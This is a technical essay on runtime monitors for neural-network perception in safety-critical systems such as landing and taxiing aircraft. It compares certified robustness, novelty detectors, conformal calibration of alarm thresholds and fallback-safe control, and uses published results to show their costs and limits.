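Published results for certified networks look much better than the coverage of stored balls. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and that provably keep that label under any change within a given radius. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, at least five percentage points above every other method in its comparison. It also reports 85.4% accuracy on unaltered images, so roughly four in ten test images get a correct label but no certificate at that radius. At a radius of 2, certified accuracy was at most 12.5%.

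There is no single record because researchers use different radii, distance measures and kinds of guarantee. The 44.3% result relies on random noise and statistical certificates. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) achieved the best CIFAR-10 results to date for deterministic certificates in Euclidean distance, and scaled the method to networks with over a billion parameters. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) beat the CIFAR-10 results in a 2023 benchmark list at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Progress has been slower when the limit applies to each pixel value separately. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) improved on the best earlier standard ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

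These figures are relevant to a system that calculates a new certificate for each input at runtime. They don't measure how many new images fall inside a stored region, because the certifier calculates a new radius around each test image, which puts every certified image at the centre of its own ball. If engineers stored all of these balls, the next photograph would probably still be about ten units from the nearest centre.

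### Rejecting or accepting uncertified inputs

When a familiar input has no certificate, the system can hand over to the fallback or use the network's answer without a proof. The Fashion-MNIST network from the rounding study shows what each choice costs. At a radius of 0.25, with the most favourable rounding analysis, 83.0% of its 10,000 test images had a certificate. The network was right on 89.1% of the images, and 79.1% were both certified and right. If a novelty detector accepts all of these images, the two policies compare as follows:

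| | Reject uncertified images | Accept all familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| Answers used | 8,298 | 10,000 |
| Answers used without a certificate | 0 | 1,702 |
| Correct answers used | 7,908 | 8,910 |
| Wrong answers used | 390 | 1,090 |
| Correct answers given up | 1,002 | 0 |

Rejecting uncertified images has an availability cost of 10%. In the runway study, individual monitors had availability costs of 7% to 16%, and Dario and colleagues considered the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use. Alarms could also be frequent. A vehicle with the same 83% coverage would trigger its fallback on 17% of decisions. If it made ten decisions a second and they were independent, an alarm would occur about every 0.6 seconds. A system that waits for a safety margin before returning control, as the Neural Simplex rover does, might then hardly use its network. In practice, consecutive images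 are similar, so the alarms would come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

Accepting all familiar images keeps the network running, but about 6,100 of the vehicle's 36,000 decisions each hour would lack a proof. In the Fashion-MNIST test, the network was wrong on 41% of the uncertified images, compared with 4.7% of the certified ones. One likely reason is that an image gets no certificate when the top label has only a small lead over another, and such close decisions are more often wrong. Rejecting the uncertified images removed nearly two-thirds of the errors.

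Engineers can raise coverage by using a smaller radius, but each certificate then guarantees the label under fewer changes to the image. At a radius of zero, every image would have a certificate, but it would cover only the unchanged image.

A better fallback makes rejection less disruptive without weakening the proof. A Safety Net uses stored table entries, and the robot of Corsi and colleagues uses an action safeguard. Both need a way to find or check a safe answer without the network, which is hard to provide for a photograph. With balls stored around the CIFAR-10 training images, at least 92% of test images would be uncertified at a radius of 1, so a system that rejected them all would use its network on at most 8% of test images.

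## How often do the detectors catch real errors?

A system that uses its network on uncertified inputs relies on a monitor to catch the network's errors. Most published tests of novelty detectors instead measure how well a detector separates images like the training data from images of another kind. A detector can do well on such a test and still miss many of the network's errors.

### Why a perfect novelty detector misses errors

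Guérin and colleagues measured the difference by simulating a perfect novelty detector. They took three standard image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine foreign sets. Three of the nine showed new kinds of object. Three were the familiar test images made brighter, blurrier or more coarsely pixelated, and three were adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network. They repeated this for two network designs, giving 54 scenarios. Because the researchers knew which images were foreign, they could calculate how well a detector that rejected exactly those images would perform.

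A network cannot correctly classify an object it has no label for, so every alarm on a new kind of object was justified. But the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario with new kinds of objects, and a smaller share when the foreign images were altered or adversarial.

The perfect detector misses the network's errors on familiar images. One of the paper's networks correctly classifies 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images. If a test mixes 10,000 of these images with 10,000 images of new objects, the network makes 630 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the others, so the perfect detector catches 94% of all errors. The share is this high because half the images show new objects. If only 100 images in 10,000 show new objects, the network makes about 624 errors on the familiar ones, and the perfect detector catches 14% of all errors.

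Altered images also cause false alarms. The same network still labels 55% of the images correctly when their brightness is tripled, so a perfect novelty detector, which would flag every one of them, would raise unnecessary alarms more than half the time.

Novelty tests can also mislead an engineer choosing between monitors. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of network errors, but not the largest share of foreign data. Building its boxes only from training images that the network classified correctly raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The other five monitors need a threshold, and the researchers used the best value for each test, which a deployed system could not know in advance.

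*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found a more extreme mismatch between recognising foreign images and catching errors. The study tested 21 detectors on 56 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random foreign one. GRAM, which checks correlations between neuron values, ranked second overall at recognising foreign images. When the task was to separate correct answers from errors on familiar images, GRAM scored 50.03%, and guessing would score 50%.

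Softmax confidence was one of the weaker novelty detectors, but it scored 84.75% at spotting errors. The network tends to give low confidence to familiar images it misclassifies, which helps reveal the errors but makes those images hard to tell from foreign ones. An alarm on such an image counts as a mistake in a novelty benchmark, although a safety engineer would want it.

Engineers can instead train a monitor on the network's known failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for a network that finds people in photographs. They trained the monitor to predict whether the network had missed anyone in an image. Without a monitor, the network found 64.3% of the people in the test images. It found about 65% on images that three standard novelty detectors accepted, so those detectors gave almost no protection. On images that the trained monitor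 accepted, the network found 84.5%.

The trained monitor depends on new failures resembling the ones it learned from, and it lost most of this advantage on unfamiliar material such as cartoons, paintings and photographs taken in bad weather. On this material, the network found an average of 34.2% of people in images that the trained monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% in images that the best novelty detector accepted.

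### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In their runway study, Dario and colleagues compare different kinds of monitor by whether they reject the network's errors. The network is a small, fast object detector that draws a rectangle around the runway in a synthetic image. The researchers discarded the 36% of standard training images that lay outside the system's stated domain, trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways, and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The test set has 2,212 images of another 79 runways, including some from outside the domain.

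An answer counts as correct only if the network reports one runway and the overlap between its rectangle and the true one is at least 70% of the area they cover together. A rectangle of the right size but shifted sideways by a fifth of its width fails, because the overlap is 67%. By this standard, the network is wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

Three monitors check each image in turn:

- The domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. The stated domain also requires clear daylight, but the dataset contains no weather records, so the monitor does not check this.
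- The novelty detector measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It raises an alarm if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The box monitor checks values from the network's last layer before the output against boxes built from correct detections.

Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all images. The safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer. The residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts. The availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects. The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, apart from rounding. The last column below follows from the others:

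| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, but mainly because they reject so many images (40.8% of the test set). Rejecting the same number at random would have cut it to 12.0%. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accept, so a pilot would have little more reason to trust an accepted answer than an unmonitored one.

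The network got about 38% of the images rejected by the box monitor wrong, compared with 22% for each of the other monitors. Adding the novelty detector to the other two monitors reduces availability by more than ten percentage points without making accepted answers more reliable.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other from the fact that their separate gains nearly add up. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates, would together have a safety gain of about 8.6%, not far below the real monitors' 9.7%.

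### Noise and frosted blur

On clean images, the novelty detector had few unusual inputs to find. In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the domain monitor could not notice the change. The results for two of the corruptions differ sharply:

| Corruption | Network error rate | Novelty detector: residual hazard | Novelty detector: availability cost | Box monitor: residual hazard |
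|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% |
| Medium noise | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 56.3% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |
| Light frosted blur | 27.2% | 22.0% | 14.4% | 22.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 40.7% | 12.4% | 43.3% | 32.4% |

The novelty detector let no errors through on noisy images because it rejected practically all of them. At the lightest noise level, this discarded correct answers on two-thirds of the images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice.

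Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the detector rejected only 19.4% of the blurred images, compared with 19.1% of the clean ones. The rejection rate barely changed because the blur left brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual ranges in most images. The detector missed about 85% of the errors, and the network's error rate on accepted images was 41%, slightly higher than on all the blurred images.

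Under heavy noise, the box monitor did worse than random rejection. The network was wrong on only 36% of the images the monitor rejected, compared with 82% of all the noisy images. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the values behind each runway the network reports, so it may have nothing to examine when noise makes the network miss the runway. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the novelty detector first, to remove obviously corrupted images, and using the box monitor on the rest.

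### Benchmarks for near and far novelty

Benchmarks that test many detectors on the same images show how much performance depends on the kind of novelty. The most widely used is OpenOOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version whose largest test uses ImageNet as the familiar data and five unfamiliar collections, two labelled "near" and three "far". ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which unfamiliar objects are close to them in meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the collections by how difficult detectors found them. "Far" therefore means that detectors did well on those collections in past tests, and an engineer cannot use the label to predict how they will do on a new kind of image.

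The table gives the share of foreign images that detectors accepted when each threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. The first two columns of results come from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which introduces a new detector and tests it on a mid-sized network. The last column comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), in which Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues used a stronger network and reported the best of 21 detectors for each collection.

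| Foreign collection | Group | Softmax confidence | Vendi detector | Best of 21, stronger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 80.9% | 70.0% | 33.1% |
| NINCO | Near | 61.2% | 41.9% | 16.9% |
| Textures | Far | 60.9% | 42.9% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 49.3% | 25.7% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 37.3% | 15.2% | 1.2% |

The last column shows clear progress, but it benefits from hindsight. Different detectors performed best on different collections, and an engineer has to choose one before knowing what inputs the network will receive.

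Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if foreign images are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is foreign and the detector performs as well as the best one did on NINCO. In 100,000 images, it would catch 83 of the 100 foreign ones and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 photographs in its validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as one of a freshwater fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. The best detector on the same strong network accepted 65.0% of these photographs. With a network more than 20 times as large (6.7 billion parameters), the rate was still 64.4%.

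Networks that compare images with written descriptions did somewhat better when they had a list of things outside the 1,000 classes. The best practical list reduced the share of missed images to 51%, and supplying the true names of the foreign objects reduced it to 6%. The networks' features were good enough to tell the objects apart, but only with names that a deployed system would not have.

Results on photographs do not carry over reliably to other fields. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 23 detectors on natural, medical and industrial images. The energy score had an AUROC of 87% when the familiar images were CIFAR-10, but 33% when they were endoscopy images and 26% when they were industrial images of wheat. In the last two cases, it usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones.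 The paper's new detector had the best average, 94%. With a standard ImageNet network, however, it accepted 83% of the unfamiliar images in SSB-hard, while an older detector accepted 71%.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a monitor goes through a test without missing a fault. If its true miss rate is p and the test contains n independent faults, the probability of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

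(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a monitor catches all 100 faults in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Supporting a claim of at most one miss in 10,000 takes 30,000 faults without a miss. If the monitor misses one of n faults, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 4.7/n.

The runway study illustrates both conditions in the rule. Under heavy noise, the novelty detector missed none of about 1,800 errors. If these errors were independent, its miss rate for such errors would be at most about 0.17%. But the images show only 79 runways, and images of the same runway are so similar that Dario and colleagues never split a runway between the training and validation sets. If the detector tends to treat all images of a runway alike, the effective number of tests is closer to 79, and the bound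 is closer to 4%. Consecutive frames from one camera fault raise the same problem. The bound also doesn't measure availability, since a detector that rejects every input never misses an error.

The other condition is that future faults must resemble the tested ones. A mismatch between them usually matters more than the sampling error in a benchmark result. Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that 655 images are enough to measure a miss rate to within about four percentage points, while the best detector's miss rate ranged from 1.2% to 65.0% depending on which foreign collection was used.

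A monitor's overall miss rate in service is the average of its miss rates for the different kinds of fault, weighted by the share of errors each kind causes. If heavy noise caused 90% of the runway network's errors and medium frosted blur caused 10%, the novelty detector would miss about 8.5% of the errors. With the proportions reversed, it would miss about 76%. Engineers can measure the miss rate only for the kinds of fault they think of, and they need evidence from operation to estimate those shares.

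## What does conformal calibration guarantee?

Conformal calibration sets a novelty detector's alarm threshold by ranking each new score among the scores of recorded examples. It limits false alarms (alarms on in-distribution inputs) if the examples are normal inputs, and missed alarms if they are faults. Either limit holds however good or bad the detector is, provided that new inputs resemble the recorded ones.

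### Ranking a new score

Suppose engineers have trained a detector and set aside n normal inputs that they did not use for training. The detector gives these calibration inputs the scores s₁, …, sₙ, where a higher score means a more unusual input. When a new input arrives with score s, its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm if p ≤ a, where a is the alarm level that the engineers have chosen.

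With n = 99 and a = 5%, p is at most 0.05 when no more than four calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, so the alarm sounds when the new score is among the five highest of all 100. If the new input is normal and came from the same source as the calibration inputs, only its order of arrival distinguishes it from them. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/100.

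For other values of n and a, let ℓ be a(n + 1), rounded down. The alarm sounds when the new score is among the ℓ highest of the n + 1 scores, which happens with probability ℓ/(n + 1), never more than a. Ties can only reduce the number of alarms, because the formula counts an equal score as larger.

The argument requires the n + 1 inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this requirement. If 99 consecutive frames come from Monday's drive and one comes from Tuesday's, the frames are not exchangeable, because Monday's frames resemble each other more than they resemble Tuesday's. The detector's training inputs are also unsuitable for calibration, because a detector usually scores them lower than new normal inputs, which would then rank too high too often.

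With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 99 inputs that is 1%, so a monitor with an alarm level below 1% would never raise an alarm, however abnormal the input.

The proof does not require the score to distinguish faults from normal inputs. A detector that outputs random numbers also has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but it catches only about 5% of faults. A density detector that assigns higher density to images of house numbers than to its own training images would also meet the limit, but would catch almost no house numbers. Calibration on normal inputs cannot limit missed alarms, because normal inputs contain no information about the scores that faults will receive.

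### The luck of one calibration set

The 5% limit is an average over both new inputs and calibration sets. A deployed system normally keeps one calibration set. If the 99 inputs in that set happen to include too few of the less typical normal inputs, the threshold is too low and the system raises too many false alarms for as long as it uses the set.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how large this effect can be. Only the ranks of the scores matter, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so each score can be replaced with the share of normal inputs that would score higher. If there are no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The alarm threshold is the ℓ-th highest calibration score, so the system's real false-alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. That quantity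 follows the distribution

Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ).

For n = 99 and a = 5%, this is Beta(5, 95), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give a real rate above 5%, and 2.5% give a rate above 10%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution. How often a calibration set gives a rate far above 5% depends on the distribution's tail.

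The table shows the chance that a system's real false-alarm rate is more than one and a half times the chosen level:

| Calibration inputs | Level of 5% | Level of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 13% | 22% |
| 999 | Under 0.1% | 7% |
| 9,999 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Lower alarm levels require larger calibration sets because fewer scores lie above the threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, note that with n calibration scores and alarm level a, the relative spread of the real false-alarm rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(na).

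Engineers can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a stricter alarm level. For example, a monitor might have 99 calibration inputs and raise an alarm only when a new input ranks in the top two of the 100. Vovk's exact formula then gives 96% confidence that the real false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that such a guarantee holds for every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. Both methods make alarms rarer, so the monitor misses more faults.

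The shared calibration set can also cause extra false alarms when a system pools evidence from many inputs. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent, but an unlucky calibration set makes them all too small at once. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large samples with three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test designed to raise a false alarm on 5% of normal batches does so on 20.5%.

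The false-alarm limit is also an average over different kinds of normal input. Suppose 90% of a car's frames come from daytime and 10% from night. False-alarm rates of 1% by day and 41% at night average to 5%, although the monitor would be useless at night. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, describe the same weakness in monitors that predict a vehicle's future behaviour, where accurate predictions for common manoeuvres can hide poor ones for rare manoeuvres. They calibrate each type of manoeuvre separately, and the car could likewise have separate calibration sets for day and night. However, the guarantee cannot usefully be narrowed to single inputs. Vovk proves that when inputs vary continuously, a prediction method with a guarantee for each individual input has to make predictions so broad that they exclude almost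 nothing.

### False alarms per frame and per run

A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of only 1% per frame can be expected to raise 360 false alarms an hour. Alarms tend to cluster on similar frames, but this does not change the average.

Reducing the expected number to one an hour would require an alarm level of 1/36,000, and therefore at least 35,999 exchangeable calibration frames.

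The remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. Engineers record n normal runs, keep only the highest score from each, and apply the p-value formula to these n maxima. A monitor with a fixed threshold raises an alarm during a run exactly when the run's highest score crosses the threshold. By the same rank argument, the share of normal runs with any false alarm is therefore at most a. With 99 recorded one-hour drives and a level of 1%, at most one normal drive in 100 would be interrupted on average.

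*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the same idea to a different error. It keeps one maximum per run so that, with a chosen probability, a check detects a condition in every frame where it holds. Monitors for robot policies, such as those in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), also limit false alarms per successful run, using thresholds that change during a task.

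The "+ 1" in the formula matters when the calibration set is small. With 20 recorded runs and a level of 5%, the correct threshold is the highest of the 20 maxima, which a new normal run exceeds with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. Without the "+ 1", the threshold would be the second highest, which 95% of the recorded runs do not exceed, but a new normal run would exceed it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected threshold like this and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

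Calibrating per run requires more data because each recorded drive contributes only one score. The new runs must also be comparable with the old ones. For example, a monitor calibrated on one-hour drives has more opportunities for a false alarm during a ten-hour drive.

The higher threshold also makes faults harder to detect. Suppose a run has 100 independent frames, normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution, and a fault raises the score by three standard deviations. With a 1% false-alarm rate per frame, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the monitor detects 75% of faults in the first faulty frame. With a 1% false-alarm rate per run, the threshold rises to 3.72, and the monitor detects only 24% in the first faulty frame. If the fault persists, the monitor has a 74% chance of detecting it within five frames, which is half a second at ten frames a second. The next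 section covers whether the system can tolerate that delay and whether sequential tests that accumulate evidence can shorten it.

### Calibrating on faults

The rank argument applies equally to faults. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses it to limit the share of dangerous situations in which a warning system gives no warning.

Suppose engineers have recorded 30 faults, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever an input's score is at least as high as the lowest score among those faults. If a new fault is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 31 ranks in the combined set. The monitor misses the new fault only if its score ranks lowest, which has a probability of 1/31, or about 3.2%.

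For a set A of recorded faults and a chosen tolerance d, Luo and colleagues prove that the probability of missing a new fault is at most

d + 1/(|A| + 1),

where |A| is the number of faults in the set. The second term is needed because ranks move in steps of 1/(|A| + 1). To keep the total below a target, engineers therefore need more than 1/target − 1 faults. A target of 5% takes at least 20, and a target of one in 10,000 takes at least 10,000. If they have fewer, the method raises an alarm on every input.

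This limit applies to a broad class of methods that use only the order of the scores, not just to the particular algorithm. Luo and colleagues prove that, with T recorded faults and a target of ε, any method in this class has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With ten faults and a target of 1%, at least 89% of safe situations would trigger an alarm.

With enough examples, calibration can limit missed dangers without causing many false alarms. Luo and colleagues tested driver warnings on two collections of real driving data, using about 50 unsafe examples in most experiments. The share of missed dangers stayed within the limit, and many configurations had false-alarm rates below 1%.

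This limit is also an average over calibration sets, so the miss rate of a monitor calibrated on few examples can exceed it. When the threshold is the lowest of 30 fault scores, the real miss rate follows Beta(1, 30) and exceeds 5% for 21% of calibration sets. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the actual monitor's miss rate is below 5% needs 59 faults, in line with the 3/n rule from the previous section. Luo and colleagues argue that such a guarantee requires a number of faults proportional to 1/ε², and their formula gives about 600 here, but it is unnecessarily loose for low miss rates.

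Luo and colleagues point out that missed warnings may be correlated. A driver who meets one dangerous situation in a lifetime may accept a 5% chance that the warning fails, but a company whose whole fleet uses the same threshold has to consider that many warnings could fail together. In the driving data, they did not find strong correlation between failures.

A monitor can meet both limits with a single threshold only if its scores separate normal inputs from faults. In the examples above, the fifth-highest normal score would have to be below the lowest fault score. Otherwise, engineers must decide which limit to give up.

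### A fallback that works without vision

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) combines a monitor calibrated on faults with a controller that, like Black-Box Simplex, always has an escape plan. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again.

The main example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. If the network fails, the aircraft still has a speed measurement but no position estimate. An ordinary Simplex fallback would then fail too, because it computes each command from the current state.

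Sinha and colleagues therefore define a recovery set as a set of safe states that a simple policy can keep the system in indefinitely, using only measurements that do not depend on the network. For the aircraft, the set is every stopped position on the runway, and the policy is to keep the brakes on. For a delivery drone, the set might be every landed position in a field.

A moving aircraft is not yet in the recovery set, so the controller must always have a way to get there without vision. Engineers first choose how large an error in the network's estimates they will tolerate. At each step, the controller then does the following:

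1. It takes the network's latest estimate and assumes that the error is within the tolerated limits.
2. It computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same command. The fallback plan uses only the reliable measurements.
3. It checks that the fallback plan stays safe and ends in the recovery set for every tolerated error and every expected disturbance.
4. If the monitor raises no alarm, it carries out the first command. After an alarm, it follows the rest of the previous step's fallback plan and then applies the recovery policy.

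Because the two plans share their first command, the aircraft can still follow the rest of the fallback plan one step later. Sinha and colleagues prove that if a safe plan exists at the start and the monitor raises an alarm no later than the first excessive error, the system remains safe. If the monitor misses that error, the next plan may start from the wrong position, and the proof no longer applies.

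A simulated drone crossing a road on which it must not land illustrates why the fallback plan has to exist before the alarm. Fallback-Safe MPC kept a landing area on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a safe plan for landing on the far side. A comparison controller looked for a landing plan only after vision had failed, and it came down on the road. These simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

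Wider error limits require the controller to leave larger safety margins in normal operation, while narrower limits make the system count smaller errors as faults and trigger the fallback more often.

### The first faulty step

The monitor uses an anomaly score that rises when an image looks unfamiliar. To calibrate the monitor, Sinha and colleagues record complete runs and the aircraft's true position. For each run in which the network's error exceeds the limits, they store the anomaly score at the first step where this happens. The stored scores form the set A.

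Taking only one step from each run avoids correlated frames, because separate runs are independent. The safety proof also depends on the first faulty step, because a monitor that misses a fault must have raised no alarm at any step up to and including that one. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the probability of no alarm at that step, which the rank argument bounds.

The resulting lemma also allows for a difference between calibration and use. Let P be the distribution of the data at the first faulty step during calibration. Let P′ be the corresponding distribution in use, for runs in which no alarm has sounded earlier. Given that a fault occurs, the probability that the monitor raises no alarm by the first faulty step is at most

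d + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV(P, P′),

where TV is the total variation distance introduced earlier. The probability that the whole run stays safe is at least 1 minus this sum.

### The taxiing simulation

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. They trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and the tolerated errors were 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in position. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same images.

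Every run began in clear conditions. In a third of runs, on average, darkness, rain, snow, motion blur or image noise then reduced visibility, by an amount that ranged from barely noticeable to almost total. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

The team recorded 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The results were:

- **Missed faults:** the measured rate stayed within the limit for every tolerance they tried.
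- **False alarms:** the share of runs in which the fallback took over without a fault was close to zero, even when the limit on missed faults was as low as 5%.
- **Safety:** with a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway.
- **Failures avoided:** more than 80% of the runs in which the fallback took over would otherwise have ended in failure.

These results required far fewer recorded runs than the network had training images. About 33 of the 100 calibration runs would have had poor visibility, and the mildest cases may not have caused a fault. Even if all 33 caused faults, the limit could not go below 1/34, or about 3%. A limit of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 faults, or about 3,000 runs at this rate.

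The remaining interventions, fewer than 20%, stopped an aircraft that would have stayed on the runway. An alarm can correctly signal an excessive error in the network's estimate and still be unnecessary for safety, because such errors do not always lead to an accident. Unnecessary alarms are more disruptive because the system cannot return to normal operation afterward.

### When future faults differ

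In the simulation, the calibration and test runs used the same mix of conditions and the same controller. The controller matters because it affects where the aircraft goes and therefore what the camera sees. During calibration, a perfect monitor with access to the true position triggered the fallback, so the aircraft stayed safe while the team collected faults. Sinha and colleagues prove that the shift term is zero under these conditions. A team at a real airport would need a separate, accurate measurement of the aircraft's position to calibrate this way.

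Suppose instead that 10% of the faults in service come from fog, in images unlike any recorded for calibration, and the rest follow the calibration distribution. The total variation distance is then 0.1, and a 5% limit on missed faults becomes 15%. If every fault in service is of a new kind, the distance is 1 and the limit is useless. The monitor might still catch the new faults, but the calibration does not guarantee it.

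Sinha and colleagues state that nobody can tightly bound the shift term without further assumptions. Before deployment, engineers have no faults from P′ to compare with their recorded ones. Even a later sample would not be enough by itself, because two finite sets of photographs normally have no image in common, whether they come from the same distribution or from distributions that never overlap. To tell these cases apart, engineers must assume something about the distributions, for example that similar images have similar probabilities.

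A more practical response is to collect faults in the new conditions and calibrate again. Luo and colleagues argue that this is feasible because a few dozen faults are often enough. Recalibrating helps only with changes that engineers notice or expect, such as moving an aircraft from American runways to European ones.

### Getting more from a few faults

Faults are often scarce, so holding some back for calibration is wasteful. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses every recorded failure both to set the alarm radius and to trigger the alarm. A person watches a robot and stops it whenever it becomes unsafe, and the system stores the state at that moment. Engineers calculate the distance from each stored state to the nearest other one, sort these distances, and choose the radius from the list. With 25 failures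 and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the radius is the 21st smallest distance. At runtime, the alarm sounds when the robot comes within that radius of any stored failure. A refined version also uses the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms.

If a share β of runs becomes unsafe and the monitor misses at most a share ε of those, at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without warning. In one simulation, a drone's controller had no information about where the obstacles were, and the drone hit them in 52% of runs. With ε at 20%, the limit on collisions without warning was 0.2 × 0.52, or 10.4% of runs. None of 50 test flights with the warning system ended in a collision.

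In November 2025, Feldman, Harp and colleagues, including researchers from the US Air Force, applied this theory in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* to the manoeuvres that test pilots fly to learn how a new aircraft behaves. The pilot has to know when to abort without knowing exactly how the aircraft will respond, because the flight is meant to measure that response.

Simulation can supply the failures in this case. The team drew the aircraft's unknown parameters at random and simulated a pilot pushing the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A run became unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The team continued until it had 50 unsafe runs, and took from each one the readings 0.25 seconds before the limit was reached. The monitor works as follows:

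1. It takes the last three sets of readings, which are 0.05 seconds apart.
2. A linear model predicts the readings 0.25 seconds ahead.
3. The monitor compares the prediction with those from recorded unsafe and safe runs.
4. It converts the result into a p-value and advises the pilot to abort if the value reaches the permitted miss rate.

A high p-value indicates danger here because the reference examples are failures. The monitor misses a failure if it hasn't raised an alert at least 0.25 seconds beforehand, so the guarantee includes the warning time. The monitor needs no simulation during the flight.

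The team repeated the procedure with ten sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested the monitors on 500 further runs. The average miss rate stayed below the permitted rate, and the monitors raised fewer false alarms than versions without the prediction step. Only a method that applied the 0.5 g limit directly to the predicted acceleration did better. That method works only when engineers can write the safety limit as a simple formula, while the general method could also learn from a slow structural analysis or a pilot's judgement.

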